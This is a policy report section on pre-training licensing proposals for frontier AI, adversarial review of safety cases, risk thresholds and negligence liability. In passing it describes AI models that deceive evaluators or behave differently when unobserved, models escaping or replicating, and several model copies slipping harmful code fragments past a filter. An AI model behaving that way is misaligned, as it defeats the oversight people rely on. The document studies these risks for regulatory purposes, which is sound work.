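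### Gating and the compute cap

Miotti and Wasil proposed the strictest version in October 2023, under the name "gating critical experiments". They sorted AI development by the amount of computing power it used:

- Below a "danger threshold", companies could carry on as before.
- Above the danger threshold, a company would need to convince a national or international regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low.
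- Above a higher "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ computing operations, no company could train a model at all. Only a proposed international institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could do so, in a closed and heavily guarded facility.

They gave no figure for the danger threshold. They described the moratorium threshold as around the size of ChatGPT. This was a hundredth of the level at which President Biden's executive order, issued the same month, required developers to report to the government. A company could therefore apply for permission only to train models smaller than the leading ones of the day. The cap would have ruled out anything much better than ChatGPT before a company could apply.

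Miotti and Wasil defended the low figure by noting that GPT-4 already matched or beat most people on several professional exams, and that some experts expected human-level AI within a few years. Better algorithms were also making models more powerful for the same amount of computing, so MAGIC would have to revise the thresholds over time. They added that the vast majority of AI development needed far less than 10²⁴ operations.

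Their examples of affirmative evidence were demanding. A company might have to show that:

- it understood how the system reached its conclusions;
- it was aware of all the facts the model knew;
- it could stop the model from ever producing certain content;
- a jailbreak would cost an attacker more than a set sum, such as $100,000.

Miotti and Wasil wanted at least compelling evidence that the system would not deceive people of its own accord, and they proposed that government inspectors audit the results. But they offered these criteria only as illustrations and conceded that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety".

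Most of these criteria also describe a finished model. Nobody can measure the cost of jailbreaking a model, or list the facts it has learned, before a company trains it. Miotti and Wasil wanted the evidence before a company built a critical system, but did not explain how the company could produce this kind of evidence so early.

Even after granting permission, governments would have kept a "kill switch", meaning the people, contacts and legal authority needed to halt a training run or withdraw a model quickly. They would have tested it every few months, for example by arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. MAGIC itself could have built powerful systems only after its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it could do so safely.

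Miotti and Wasil suggested that the British government's AI taskforce, which soon became AISI, could ensure that developers went through the process before each critical experiment. They hoped most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the November 2023 summit. No such treaty followed, and AISI never gained the role they had suggested.

### Four kinds of evidence for affirmative safety

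Akash Wasil and five new co-authors returned to the idea in 2024, this time without a compute cap. Regulators would choose the categories of risk, such as biological weapons, loss of control, economic shocks and discrimination, and set a threshold for each. The paper's example thresholds were as low as one in 100,000. A developer would have to show that both its development and its deployment practices kept the risks below those thresholds.

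The paper groups the evidence into technical evidence, which may be behavioural, cognitive or developmental, and operational evidence about the company.

- **Behavioural evidence** concerns what a model does. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice helps to train a model on a task by giving it feedback, and an expert then checks the results. If the model has learned to give answers that merely look right to the novice, the training method has failed to prevent deception.
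- **Cognitive evidence** concerns what happens inside a model. Testers could train some models to follow instructions at all times and others to ignore them whenever the evaluator seems inattentive. The developer would then have to pick out the deceptive models using only cases in which both kinds gave identical answers, so that it had to rely on its tools for examining their internal workings.
- **Developmental evidence** concerns how a developer makes a model. It might, for instance, prove mathematically that a certain training process always produces a model with a particular safety property.
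- **Operational evidence** concerns the company. Independent experts could assess its safety culture as international teams do at nuclear plants, by watching staff at work, interviewing them and examining past decisions.

Some of these four kinds of evidence are more useful before training than others. Behavioural and cognitive evidence require a trained model, so a developer applying for permission would have to use results from an earlier one. That makes some sense for sandwiching, because it tests a training method as well as a model. OpenAI ran a similar experiment in which a model the size of GPT-2 supervised the training of the much more capable GPT-4, to simulate people supervising a model smarter than themselves. But success with GPT-4 would be only indirect evidence about a superhuman model.

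Developmental evidence suits a training licence best, because a proof about the process could be ready before the run began. However, this kind of evidence was the least mature. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that there were few examples of formal safety guarantees for frontier systems, and that designs with such guarantees might cost more or take longer than ordinary methods. They thought that if someone found a design that worked, governments might have to require developers to use it for models above a certain level of capability.

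A developer could supply most of its operational evidence before training a model, because the company already exists. A regulator that relied on this evidence would mainly be judging the company, which would fit the company-wide regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan later recommended. But a careful company can still be wrong about what its next model will do.

Wasil and colleagues wanted a regulatory body to review the evidence, but did not specify a deadline, an application form or a route of appeal. They also did not say how much of the evidence a developer would have to provide before training and how much before release.

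### The Responsible Advanced AI Act

The Center for AI Policy supplied a procedure in its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), which went online on 11 March, a month before the announcement. The Center said the act matched one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, which had consulted more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI laboratories.

Mowshowitz's section-by-section reading, which quotes the bill at length, describes four tiers:

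- Low concern, which at first meant any system trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations. These systems faced no restrictions.
- Medium concern, which meant larger systems that did not belong in a higher tier. The developer had to register its training plan in advance and test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any of a set of benchmarks, the developer had to stop training and report it.
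- High concern, which meant systems with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, and systems at or very near the frontier. These needed permits.
- Extremely high concern, which a new federal agency would define within 12 months. It would have 30 months to write the rules for deploying such systems.

Both proposals used a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, but the bill placed duties on developers who reached it, while Miotti and Wasil's cap barred them from training beyond it.

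A high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the possession of the weights and the deployment. Each training permit would cover one system, and developers would have to apply again to add features that were not in the original application. Developers of specialised tools, such as fraud detectors and weather forecasting systems, could use a form of less than two pages.

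The agency would score an application to train a model on:

1. the maximum capabilities the developer intended the model to have, and its explanation of why they were safe;
2. how far it had a theory that predicted how those capabilities would develop;
3. its plan for departures from the prediction, including a complete halt and a report to the government;
4. a clear limit on computing power, with a schedule;
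5. protection against the model escaping during training;
6. its plan for detecting attempts at unauthorised access;
7. a plan for who would receive what information, inside the company and in government, as training went on.

The score would also reflect the developer's resources, its reputation and its past success in forecasting capabilities.

Of the three proposals, this one deals most directly with how to judge an untrained model. The developer would have to make a prediction and commit to what it will do if the prediction fails, rather than prove anything about the finished system. Suppose a developer forecasts that halfway through training its model will solve a tenth of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and the model solves half of them. The developer's theory is evidently wrong, so its explanation of why the finished model will be safe is no longer reliable, and its plan should require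 it to stop.

However, a high score could hide a gap that would make a safety case fail. For instance, excellent security might make up for a poor explanation of why the intended capabilities were safe. Mowshowitz disliked the scoring because he wanted more clear, fixed requirements, so that a company would know what it had to do before spending heavily on preparations.

Three officials, chosen at random from a group appointed by the head of the agency, would decide each application within 60 days. The bill called these human officials "AI Judges". The judges would have help from private technical evaluators and could attach conditions or ask for revisions. A company that lost could appeal to a board, which could consider the application afresh, and then to the courts.

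Mowshowitz thought this structure was suited to protecting the innocent from punishment, but that the worse mistake here would be to approve a dangerous model. Giving the developer several chances to win makes that mistake more likely. However, Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, noted that it also gave a second official legal standing to challenge the head of the agency for not being cautious enough.

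Someone who trained a model after the agency had refused permission could go to prison for 10 to 25 years, but using or improving a frontier model without applying at all risked only six months to a year. Mowshowitz pointed out that this was an odd incentive.

### Objections to the bill and the 2025 version

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it would restrict people before they had done any harm. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. He objected especially to the agency's power to make rules. The agency could skip the usual waiting period for a new rule if it judged that the delay would create a major security risk. If Congress rejected a rule, the agency could change one important threshold or consequence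 by 20% and treat the result as a different rule.

Mowshowitz, who supported much of the bill, agreed with Chilson about the 20% clause and wanted it removed. He was more comfortable with the emergency exception, because Congress and the courts could still review a rule that had taken effect early.

Chilson repeated his criticism in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. In July the Center's director, Green-Lowe (2024), replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempted harmless systems such as weather forecasting models, and that regulators would have to treat open-source projects fairly. The first claim slightly overstated the exemption, since the bill lists weather forecasting among the systems that qualify for the short form. Mowshowitz thought the bill promised more on open-source models than it could deliver. A developer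 that publishes its weights cannot monitor the model, shut it down or prevent people from altering it, so it would do badly on most of the criteria for deployment.

The agency's discretion was a more serious problem for training permits. If reputation counts towards the score, a company that follows every rule still cannot be sure of a permit, and officials could favour established companies or punish a company the president dislikes. Mowshowitz recognised this danger but also saw that a regulator unable to consider whether a company was reckless would need much stricter rules for everyone. Robins worried instead that the law would achieve little unless the officials in charge wholeheartedly embraced its purpose. He also thought developers might train a frontier model on scattered computers that the government was not watching, in which case the agency might never learn that they should have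 applied for a permit.

The Center for AI Policy released a new version in April 2025. According to its announcement (Center for AI Policy, 2025), the new version exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, and required independent auditors to confirm a model's safeguards before the government issued a deployment permit. A new federal office would review the audits and could demand further safeguards. The announcement mentions security standards for data centres, but no permit for training. The main check had moved to after training, when auditors could examine the finished model.

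This made the auditors' task easier, but gave up much of the protection against harm during training. The spending limit also left out many companies. Even so, the Center called the bill "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress and "something like the minimum" needed to protect humanity in *Model Legislation* (2025). The Center invited congressional offices to take any part they found useful.

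### Could any developer have got permission?

The three proposals of 2023 and 2024 differ most in how likely they were to let a frontier company train its next model.

| Proposal | What triggers the duty | Who judges | Chance of approval for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gating with a compute cap (2023) | Computing power above an unspecified danger threshold | A regulator certified by MAGIC | None for a company above 10²⁴ operations |
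| Affirmative safety (2024) | A highly capable system that poses risks to society | A government regulator | Depends on the risk thresholds and the proof required |
| Responsible Advanced AI Act (2024) | A dangerous capability, or a place at or near the frontier | Three officials, then an appeals board and the courts | Possible, at the officials' discretion |

Miotti and Wasil themselves supplied the best argument against requiring evidence of safety before training. If experts do not know how to show that an advanced system is safe, the requirement is a ban. They found the lack of evidence concerning but did not see it as a reason to lower the standard, and they expected that companies might have to explore new methods to satisfy a regulator. Under their proposal, research on applications such as cancer detection would mostly continue, and MAGIC would study how to control powerful systems.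 Stopping frontier companies from training was part of the purpose, since Miotti and Wasil wanted to end the race between these companies.

Mowshowitz gave a similar answer about the highest tier of the 2024 bill. When writing rules for that tier, the agency was to consider whether developers had mathematical proof that a system was robustly aligned, and whether it was inherently unable to replicate by itself or help with weapons of mass destruction. He expected any system that belonged in the tier to fail these tests, and thought it should, because nobody would know how to deploy it safely until researchers found better methods.

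The objection is weaker against the other tiers, because officials could approve a good plan without demanding proof. Its strength against affirmative safety is harder to judge. The developer of a fairly weak model might succeed with an inability argument, but it would have to persuade the regulator before training that its forecast was accurate enough to meet a very low risk threshold. If the regulator required firm evidence for figures like one in 100,000, few applications for frontier models would succeed.

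Experience since 2023 counts against the particular cap that Miotti and Wasil chose. Developers have trained many models with far more than 10²⁴ operations, and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale that Miotti and Wasil feared. The cap would have prevented these models and whatever good they have done. But the absence of a catastrophe does not prove that training them was a reasonable risk at the time. Wasil and colleagues quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights, and Feynman argued that the safe return of those flights did not guarantee that later ones would be safe, because nobody fully understood the damage.

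### Whether any law had adopted the idea by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no American, British or EU law required a developer to get permission before training a frontier model. The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. The company does not have to wait for approval. China's security assessments apply to AI services for the public, not to training.

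The laws in California and New York cover some of the dangers that prompted the proposals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that both laws count a model evading its developer's control as a possible catastrophic risk. But the laws rely on published frameworks and reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same emphasis in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and in international rules, and calls it an emerging consensus.

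Federal policy was no closer to a training licence. The June 2026 executive order disclaimed any requirement for a permit to develop or release models. The informal control that followed applied to release. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.6 when, according to the Center for American Progress, it limited the model's launch to a few trusted partners in June at the government's request. Axios reported in July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

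*The Frontier Act* (2026), a US House bill, proposed federal oversight of both the development and the deployment of frontier AI. But the *Frontier Act Section by Section* summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026) describes annual independent audits, registration and a report to accompany each new model, rather than a permit to train one. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, another draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, so a state probably could not introduce its own training licence during that time.

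Some campaigners and legislators still wanted to intervene earlier. ControlAI, the group for which Miotti and Wasil had worked, proposed an American regulator that would license developers and check for risks before, during and after development. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. According to the Free State Foundation (2026), the halt would last until Congress passed laws to ensure, among other things, that future AI products were "safe and effective" and that AI did not displace jobs. The bill would restrict the supply of computing power, but a developer that already had enough could train a new model without presenting evidence that it was safe.

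## How a regulator would test a safety case

The power to refuse a licence is of little use to a regulator that cannot tell a sound safety case from a weak one. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed a review procedure that a regulator or an industry committee could run. As in a trial, independent experts argue against the developer before any decision is made.

### From published guidelines to a withdrawn certificate

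The regulator would first publish guidelines on the evidence it expects, as Britain's nuclear regulator does in its Safety Assessment Principles. Developers would then know what they had to prove, and outside experts could object to a weak standard before a company relied on it.

The regulator would also set lower risk thresholds for more severe harms. Clymer and colleagues took this idea from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which uses a grid with five levels of severity and five of probability. A frequency that is acceptable for a minor fault can be unacceptable for a crash. For AI, the harms might range from the deaths of 10 to 100 people to "total human disempowerment", which should have a far lower threshold.

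The developer would build its case in six steps:

1. Describe the whole system, including the software and staff around the model, and the setting in which it will operate.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify any assumptions about the setting, for instance that customers who can train the model further will obey the terms of service.
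4. Divide the system into smaller parts, such as one copy of the model and the filter that checks its answers.
5. Argue that no part is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Argue that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.

The last step is easy to neglect. A filter might stop any single copy of the model from writing a complete malicious program, but fail to detect several copies each writing a harmless-looking fragment of one.

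A team of outside experts would then write a risk case, a document arguing that the system is unsafe. If the developer claimed that its staff would catch any hacker who misused the model, the risk case might describe an attack that the monitoring had missed. The two sides would answer each other several times and meet in person. Clymer and colleagues point to the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where outside experts debate and formally vote. Members of the public can often take part, and the discussion goes on the public record unless it involves trade secrets.

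The regulator would consider both the safety case and the risk case before deciding. Clymer and colleagues wanted the risk case to receive at least as much expert effort as the safety case, and suggested that regulators fund red-teaming organisations to achieve this. Matching the developer's effort would be expensive, since its staff may have worked on the model for months before the outsiders first see it.

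The procedure does not specify what happens if both cases are plausible. If the burden of proof is on the developer, as Wasil and colleagues proposed, a serious objection that the developer cannot answer should be enough for a refusal. But a capable red team can nearly always imagine one more route to catastrophe, so the regulator would need a rule for which objections the developer must answer.

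Approval would last for a "deployment window", and the developer would need a new assessment to extend it. During the window, independent auditors would keep checking whether the case held. It might fail if, for instance, users discovered a new jailbreak or a model that keeps learning during use picked up dangerous knowledge. If new evidence invalidated the case, the regulator would withdraw the certificate immediately.

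### Turning recurring arguments into fixed standards

Clymer and colleagues worried that reviews of whole safety cases might not be objective, so they wanted regulators to convert guidelines into "hard standards" where possible. Aviation already uses both safety cases and hard standards. For example, an aircraft's navigation system must estimate the aircraft's position to within 10 nautical miles, with a specified reliability.

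Their example for AI starts from Anthropic's promise to protect a model's weights in specific ways if the model could survive and replicate on the internet. The argument behind the promise is that a model is probably safe if at least one of these conditions holds:

- it cannot replicate by itself;
- its weights are secure, and the company monitors its actions on the servers well enough.

A regulator that repeatedly received this argument could set a standard replication test and a standard level of security and monitoring. Later developers would then have to pass the test or meet the security and monitoring standard, but they would not have to make the argument again.

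Clymer and colleagues wanted regulators to state which argument each standard came from, which would help officials notice when a standard no longer made sense. For example, a model that cannot replicate itself might still help a terrorist, so passing the replication test would not be evidence against that danger.

### Three thresholds that cannot be compared directly

The papers of 2024 give very different figures for acceptable risk, all of them only as illustrations.

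| Proposal | Highest acceptable probability | Harm | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | 0.1% | A catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage | One deployment window, of no fixed length |
| Wasil and colleagues | 1 in 100,000 | Any one of several harms, such as a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons | Not stated |
| Buhl and colleagues | 1 in 10 million | An event with 1,000 or more deaths | One year |

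Wasil and colleagues used the same figure for cyberattacks, loss of control and other major threats to national security. They allowed 1 in 10,000 for misinformation and discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for economic shocks and concentration of power.

The figure from Buhl and colleagues looks the strictest, but how much stricter depends on the time periods the other two figures leave unspecified. If a deployment window lasts a year, Clymer and colleagues allow 10,000 times as much risk as Buhl and colleagues. If it lasts a month and the developer renews it every time, the yearly risk is about 1.2%, or roughly 120,000 times as much. The figure from Wasil and colleagues would be 100 times as high as that of Buhl and colleagues if it covered one year, but only ten times as high if it covered a decade.

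The papers also differ in which harms they count. Clymer and colleagues would count a cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody as a catastrophe, but it would not count towards the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Wasil and colleagues applied their limits to a developer's practices in general, while the other two papers concern a particular system.

A limit for each system can also allow a large total risk. Suppose five developers each release two systems a year for four years, and each of the 40 systems has one deployment window with exactly a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

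1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.039, or about 3.9%.

A regulator that considered each application separately would approve all 40. To keep the total risk at 0.1%, it would have to lower the limit for each window to about 1 in 40,000. The same flaw could affect many models, so the risks might not be independent. In that case catastrophes would tend to occur together, which would raise the chance of several but somewhat lower the chance of at least one.

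Nobody could check a yearly risk as small as 1 in 10 million by waiting for accidents, because it would take about 30 million system-years of use without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk was below that level. Developers would have to estimate the risk in other ways. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimates for rare or new catastrophes rely on debatable assumptions. The result may be a very broad range instead of a clear line. The paper recommends a margin of safety and thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

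Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to avoid the problem by using a broad description of acceptable risk, or a capability threshold as a substitute. Either approach is more practical, but a regulator could not add up 40 such judgements to find the total risk from the industry.

### The Nimrod and the case for a second document

Clymer and colleagues proposed risk cases in response to criticism of safety cases in older industries by the engineer Nancy Leveson and the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems Leveson identified in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

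Haddon-Cave had investigated an extreme example. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaking onto a hot pipe set fire to a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A safety case produced only a year or two earlier had missed the danger. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, described what had gone wrong:

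- The original manufacturers wrote the safety case, for several hundred thousand pounds.
- The crews and engineers who operated the aircraft had no part in it, and very few knew it existed.
- Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon.
- It left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

His 2009 review found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Their conclusions tended to be the ones the customer wanted, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance. Witnesses had made some of the same complaints to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector testified there that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

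Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry of Defence rename safety cases "Risk Cases", to stress that their purpose was to manage risk rather than assume safety. The regulator and the armed services would write them in place of the manufacturer, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Clymer and colleagues kept the developer's safety case and adopted Haddon-Cave's name for a second document, written by its opponents.

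The proposed risk case addresses confirmation bias directly, since it gives someone the job of looking for evidence of danger. It would not have helped much at that PowerPoint session, though, because a risk case is useful only if decision-makers read it carefully and are willing to say no.

Leveson instead preferred to make engineers follow a set process. In a message to an email list on system safety, she argued that this avoids confirmation bias, because the engineers do not choose what to tell the regulator and cannot ignore negative evidence (Leveson, 2014). According to *All we can do is find problems* (2020), a blogger's report of one of her talks, she also wanted engineers to identify safety requirements while designing a system, rather than evaluating its safety afterwards.

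Wilkinson defended safety cases for offshore oil platforms in a reply to Leveson on the US Chemical Safety Board's website. Britain had introduced them offshore because the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster concluded that detailed rules alone were not enough. Wilkinson argued that rules could never have kept up with changes in technology. This argument is at least as strong for frontier AI, where nobody yet knows which process would make a very capable model safe.

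### Do safety cases work elsewhere?

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, found very little research on whether the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. The main study of the effectiveness of safety cases relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes".

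Better evidence would be hard to get because companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data, and managers are unlikely to pay for a second version of the same safety work so that researchers can compare the results. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at the University of York, still thought there were good reasons to expect safety cases to help. They dismissed some objections, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but found the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reported research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

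Inquiries such as Haddon-Cave's show how a safety case can fail, but not how often, because governments hold such inquiries after accidents. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries and suggested that hospitals might do better to use them to set out risks than to prove to a regulator that the risks were acceptable.

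For AI regulators, this evidence supports trying safety cases but not relying on them alone. It offers even less guidance on risk cases of the kind Clymer and colleagues proposed, because the Nimrod review recommended something different.

### What the reviewers would need

Buhl and colleagues considered a capable review body one of the most important conditions for using safety cases well. Ideally, it would have:

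- experts in both frontier AI and risk assessment, with enough time to examine each case in depth;
- access to the model, and powers to gather information;
- a secure way to receive and store confidential documents;
- a check on its own decisions, such as an appeals process or regular audits.

Model access matters because reviewers should not take all the evidence on trust. Buhl and colleagues suggested that reviewers repeat selected capability evaluations. METR's reviewers could do little of this when they assessed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

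Outside organisations could fill gaps in the regulator's expertise or write the risk case. They could also fill gaps in expertise in a company's internal review. Buhl and colleagues wanted governments to help fund such organisations, but did not think regulators had to wait until there were many of them.

The aftermath of the Nimrod crash suggests that staffing would be difficult even with political support. Britain set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), in April 2010. Two years later, the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* found that the MAA was independent and carried out proper audits, but had never been fully staffed. The team that ran its incident-reporting system had also been unable to make full use of the information because of other priorities. An AI regulator would face the same problem while competing for staff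 with some of the richest companies in the world.

### Criticism from safety engineers

In March 2026, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, also at York, criticised how AI researchers had borrowed safety cases. Their paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, notes that Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues justified safety cases partly by their use in other industries. This justification fails if AI researchers abandon the methods of those industries.

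An AI safety researcher could answer that nobody has shown the established methods work, as Habli himself had pointed out. But this answer also weakens the original reason for borrowing safety cases.

The York authors objected most to Clymer and colleagues' focus on whether to deploy a finished system. Clymer and colleagues mentioned only briefly that their method could also inform decisions about training. The York authors argued that aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout design and manufacture, not because test flights end without a crash. A fuller safety case for a model that knows about biological weapons would explain what the developer did about dangerous material in the training data, how it trained the model to refuse requests, and which safeguards it added because the refusals were imperfect.

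This criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who wanted developers to start the safety case before training and update it after release. The AI researcher could also reply that engineers choose the properties of a jet engine, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it. The safety case therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model, even though they are imperfect. This explanation is fair but not reassuring, because it means developers have less control over the safety of their product.

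Feakins and colleagues also rejected hard standards, arguing that a safety case should change with the system and that fixed rules remove this flexibility. But Clymer and colleagues had proposed such standards only where appropriate, and a regulator with few experts has a strong reason to avoid reviewing the same argument from scratch each time.

The York authors pointed out that Haddon-Cave had meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected the idea. He had not proposed adding a second document written by opponents, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence against one. Engineers have also recognised the need for opposition. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave cited a warning by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at York, that safety cases need people skilled enough to challenge their assumptions, and that such people are too often missing.

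The most useful suggestion for a regulator in the York paper is the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This requires a developer to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, whereas a simple threshold would let it stop once the estimated risk was low enough. The developer then records the remaining risk, and a named person or body takes responsibility for accepting it.

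Used alone, this principle could let a company release a very dangerous model because further safeguards were too expensive. Buhl and colleagues describe how other industries prevent this by combining the principle with two risk thresholds. Above the upper threshold, the regulator forbids the activity, whatever it would cost to make it safer. Below the lower one, the company doesn't have to do anything more. Between the two, it has to take every reasonable precaution.

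## Evidence of reasonable care after harm

A developer writes a safety case before it releases a model, but the document may also matter after the model has done harm. If victims or a public official sued, a court would have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The safety case would give the court a dated record of what the developer foresaw, what it tested and why it released the model.

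### What a claimant has to prove

In common-law countries, people who suffer accidental harm usually sue for negligence. A claimant has to prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant had an obligation to take care not to harm people in the claimant's position.
- Breach: the defendant did not take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible person in its position would have taken.
- Causation: the breach led to the harm.
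- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss for which the law gives compensation.

California's civil code already has a general rule that people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill" (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

A safety case is most useful as evidence about breach. If it described a danger and the developer did nothing, the claimant can easily show that the developer foresaw the harm. If it omitted a danger that other companies had reported, the claimant can argue that a careful developer would have looked for it.

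A safety case may also help prove causation. Suppose it states that a filter prevents users from getting help to attack a water plant, and the developer switches the filter off for a month. If an attack follows, the developer will find it hard to argue that the filter would have made no difference. The safety case is less helpful for establishing a duty of care, because courts have not settled what a developer owes to strangers when a criminal uses its model to harm them.

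### False claims and careless decisions

Two of the 2024 papers proposed this role, each very briefly. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to hold developers liable if their safety claims were "later falsified". Buhl and colleagues suggested that regulators could use a safety case to assess in retrospect whether a developer had been negligent in deploying a model.

The two proposals would treat an honest mistake differently. Suppose a developer runs the best available tests and concludes that its model cannot help a novice to make a nerve agent, and then a novice uses the model to make one. The developer is liable on a literal reading of Bengio and colleagues, because its claim was false. It might escape liability under the approach of Buhl and colleagues, because it was careful even though it was wrong. Liability for a false assurance is closer to liability under a seller's warranty,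 where a buyer who relied on the promise has to show that it was untrue, but not that the seller was careless.

A rule against false claims also gives developers a reason to be vague. One counterexample disproves the claim that a model "cannot" help a novice, but even a catastrophe does not strictly disprove the claim that the yearly risk was below one in 10 million, since unlikely events sometimes happen. Vague wording offers less protection in a negligence suit, where the court judges the decision to release the model as well as the words used to justify it.

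Bengio and colleagues may not have intended such a strict rule. They also wanted developers to answer for harms a developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, which is close to ordinary negligence. These included harms that foreseeably result from deploying powerful systems whose behaviour the developer cannot predict. A company that knew its model was unpredictable when it released it therefore could not use that unpredictability as an excuse.

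### How one estimate could decide a case

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. The case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, concerned a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. A precaution is owed if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. If the precaution makes the accident less likely without ruling it out, P is the reduction in probability.

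Suppose an extra month of security work would cost a developer $20 million, and the accident it guards against would cause a loss of $50 billion. If the work reduces the probability of the accident by 1 in 1,000, the expected saving is $50 million, and skipping the work is negligent. If the reduction is only 1 in 10,000, the expected saving is $5 million, and the developer may reasonably skip it. The expected saving equals the cost of the work when the reduction is 1 in 2,500.

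The estimate in the safety case could therefore decide the suit. Estimates for rare catastrophes can easily differ by a factor of ten, and the developer usually knows more about its model than anyone else. The court does not have to accept the developer's figure, because the test is what a reasonable developer would have believed. But a claimant who argues for a higher figure needs an expert to defend it, perhaps years later and without having seen the model as it was at the time.

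A record of disagreement among the company's reviewers would help the claimant. If half of them believed the higher estimate and half the lower one, and the company had no reason to prefer either group, the average reduction would be 5.5 in 10,000. The expected saving would be $27.5 million, so the company should have done the work. A weight of just over one-third on the higher estimate would have been enough to justify it. A safety case that reported only the lower estimate would hide the disagreement.

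Judges and juries seldom do such calculations explicitly. They are more likely to ask whether the company ignored a cheap way to avoid a serious danger. But the written estimate would still influence what they considered cheap and how serious they thought the danger was.

### SB 1047 from March to August 2024

California's legislature came close to giving a safety document a defined role in lawsuits. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), on 7 February 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) shows that legislators revised the bill often, including five times between early June and late August.

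In the March version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or likely to perform as well as such models. To make the determination, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. It had to allow a margin for safety and consider how people might modify the model after training. One hazardous capability was making it significantly easier to cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

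This was an inability argument written into law, which the developer would certify under penalty of perjury to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model, provided it had a written safety and security protocol, a way to shut the model down and other safeguards, and no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, called the requirements "confusing and infeasible" and wanted the federal government to deal with the issue. The objection about feasibility had some merit, since a developer would have had to rule out capabilities in a model that did not yet exist.

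On 16 April, California legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, but kept the perjury penalty. The bill excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had the required safeguards. But an exemption was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk, and a risk counted as foreseeable if any developer of a comparable model had already identified it. The bill did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so on a literal reading a company could have been at fault for missing a risk that its competitor had kept secret.

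In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed amendments removing the exemption. Every developer of a covered model would need a protocol, but by this stage the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The committee stressed that the bill did not create a licensing system.

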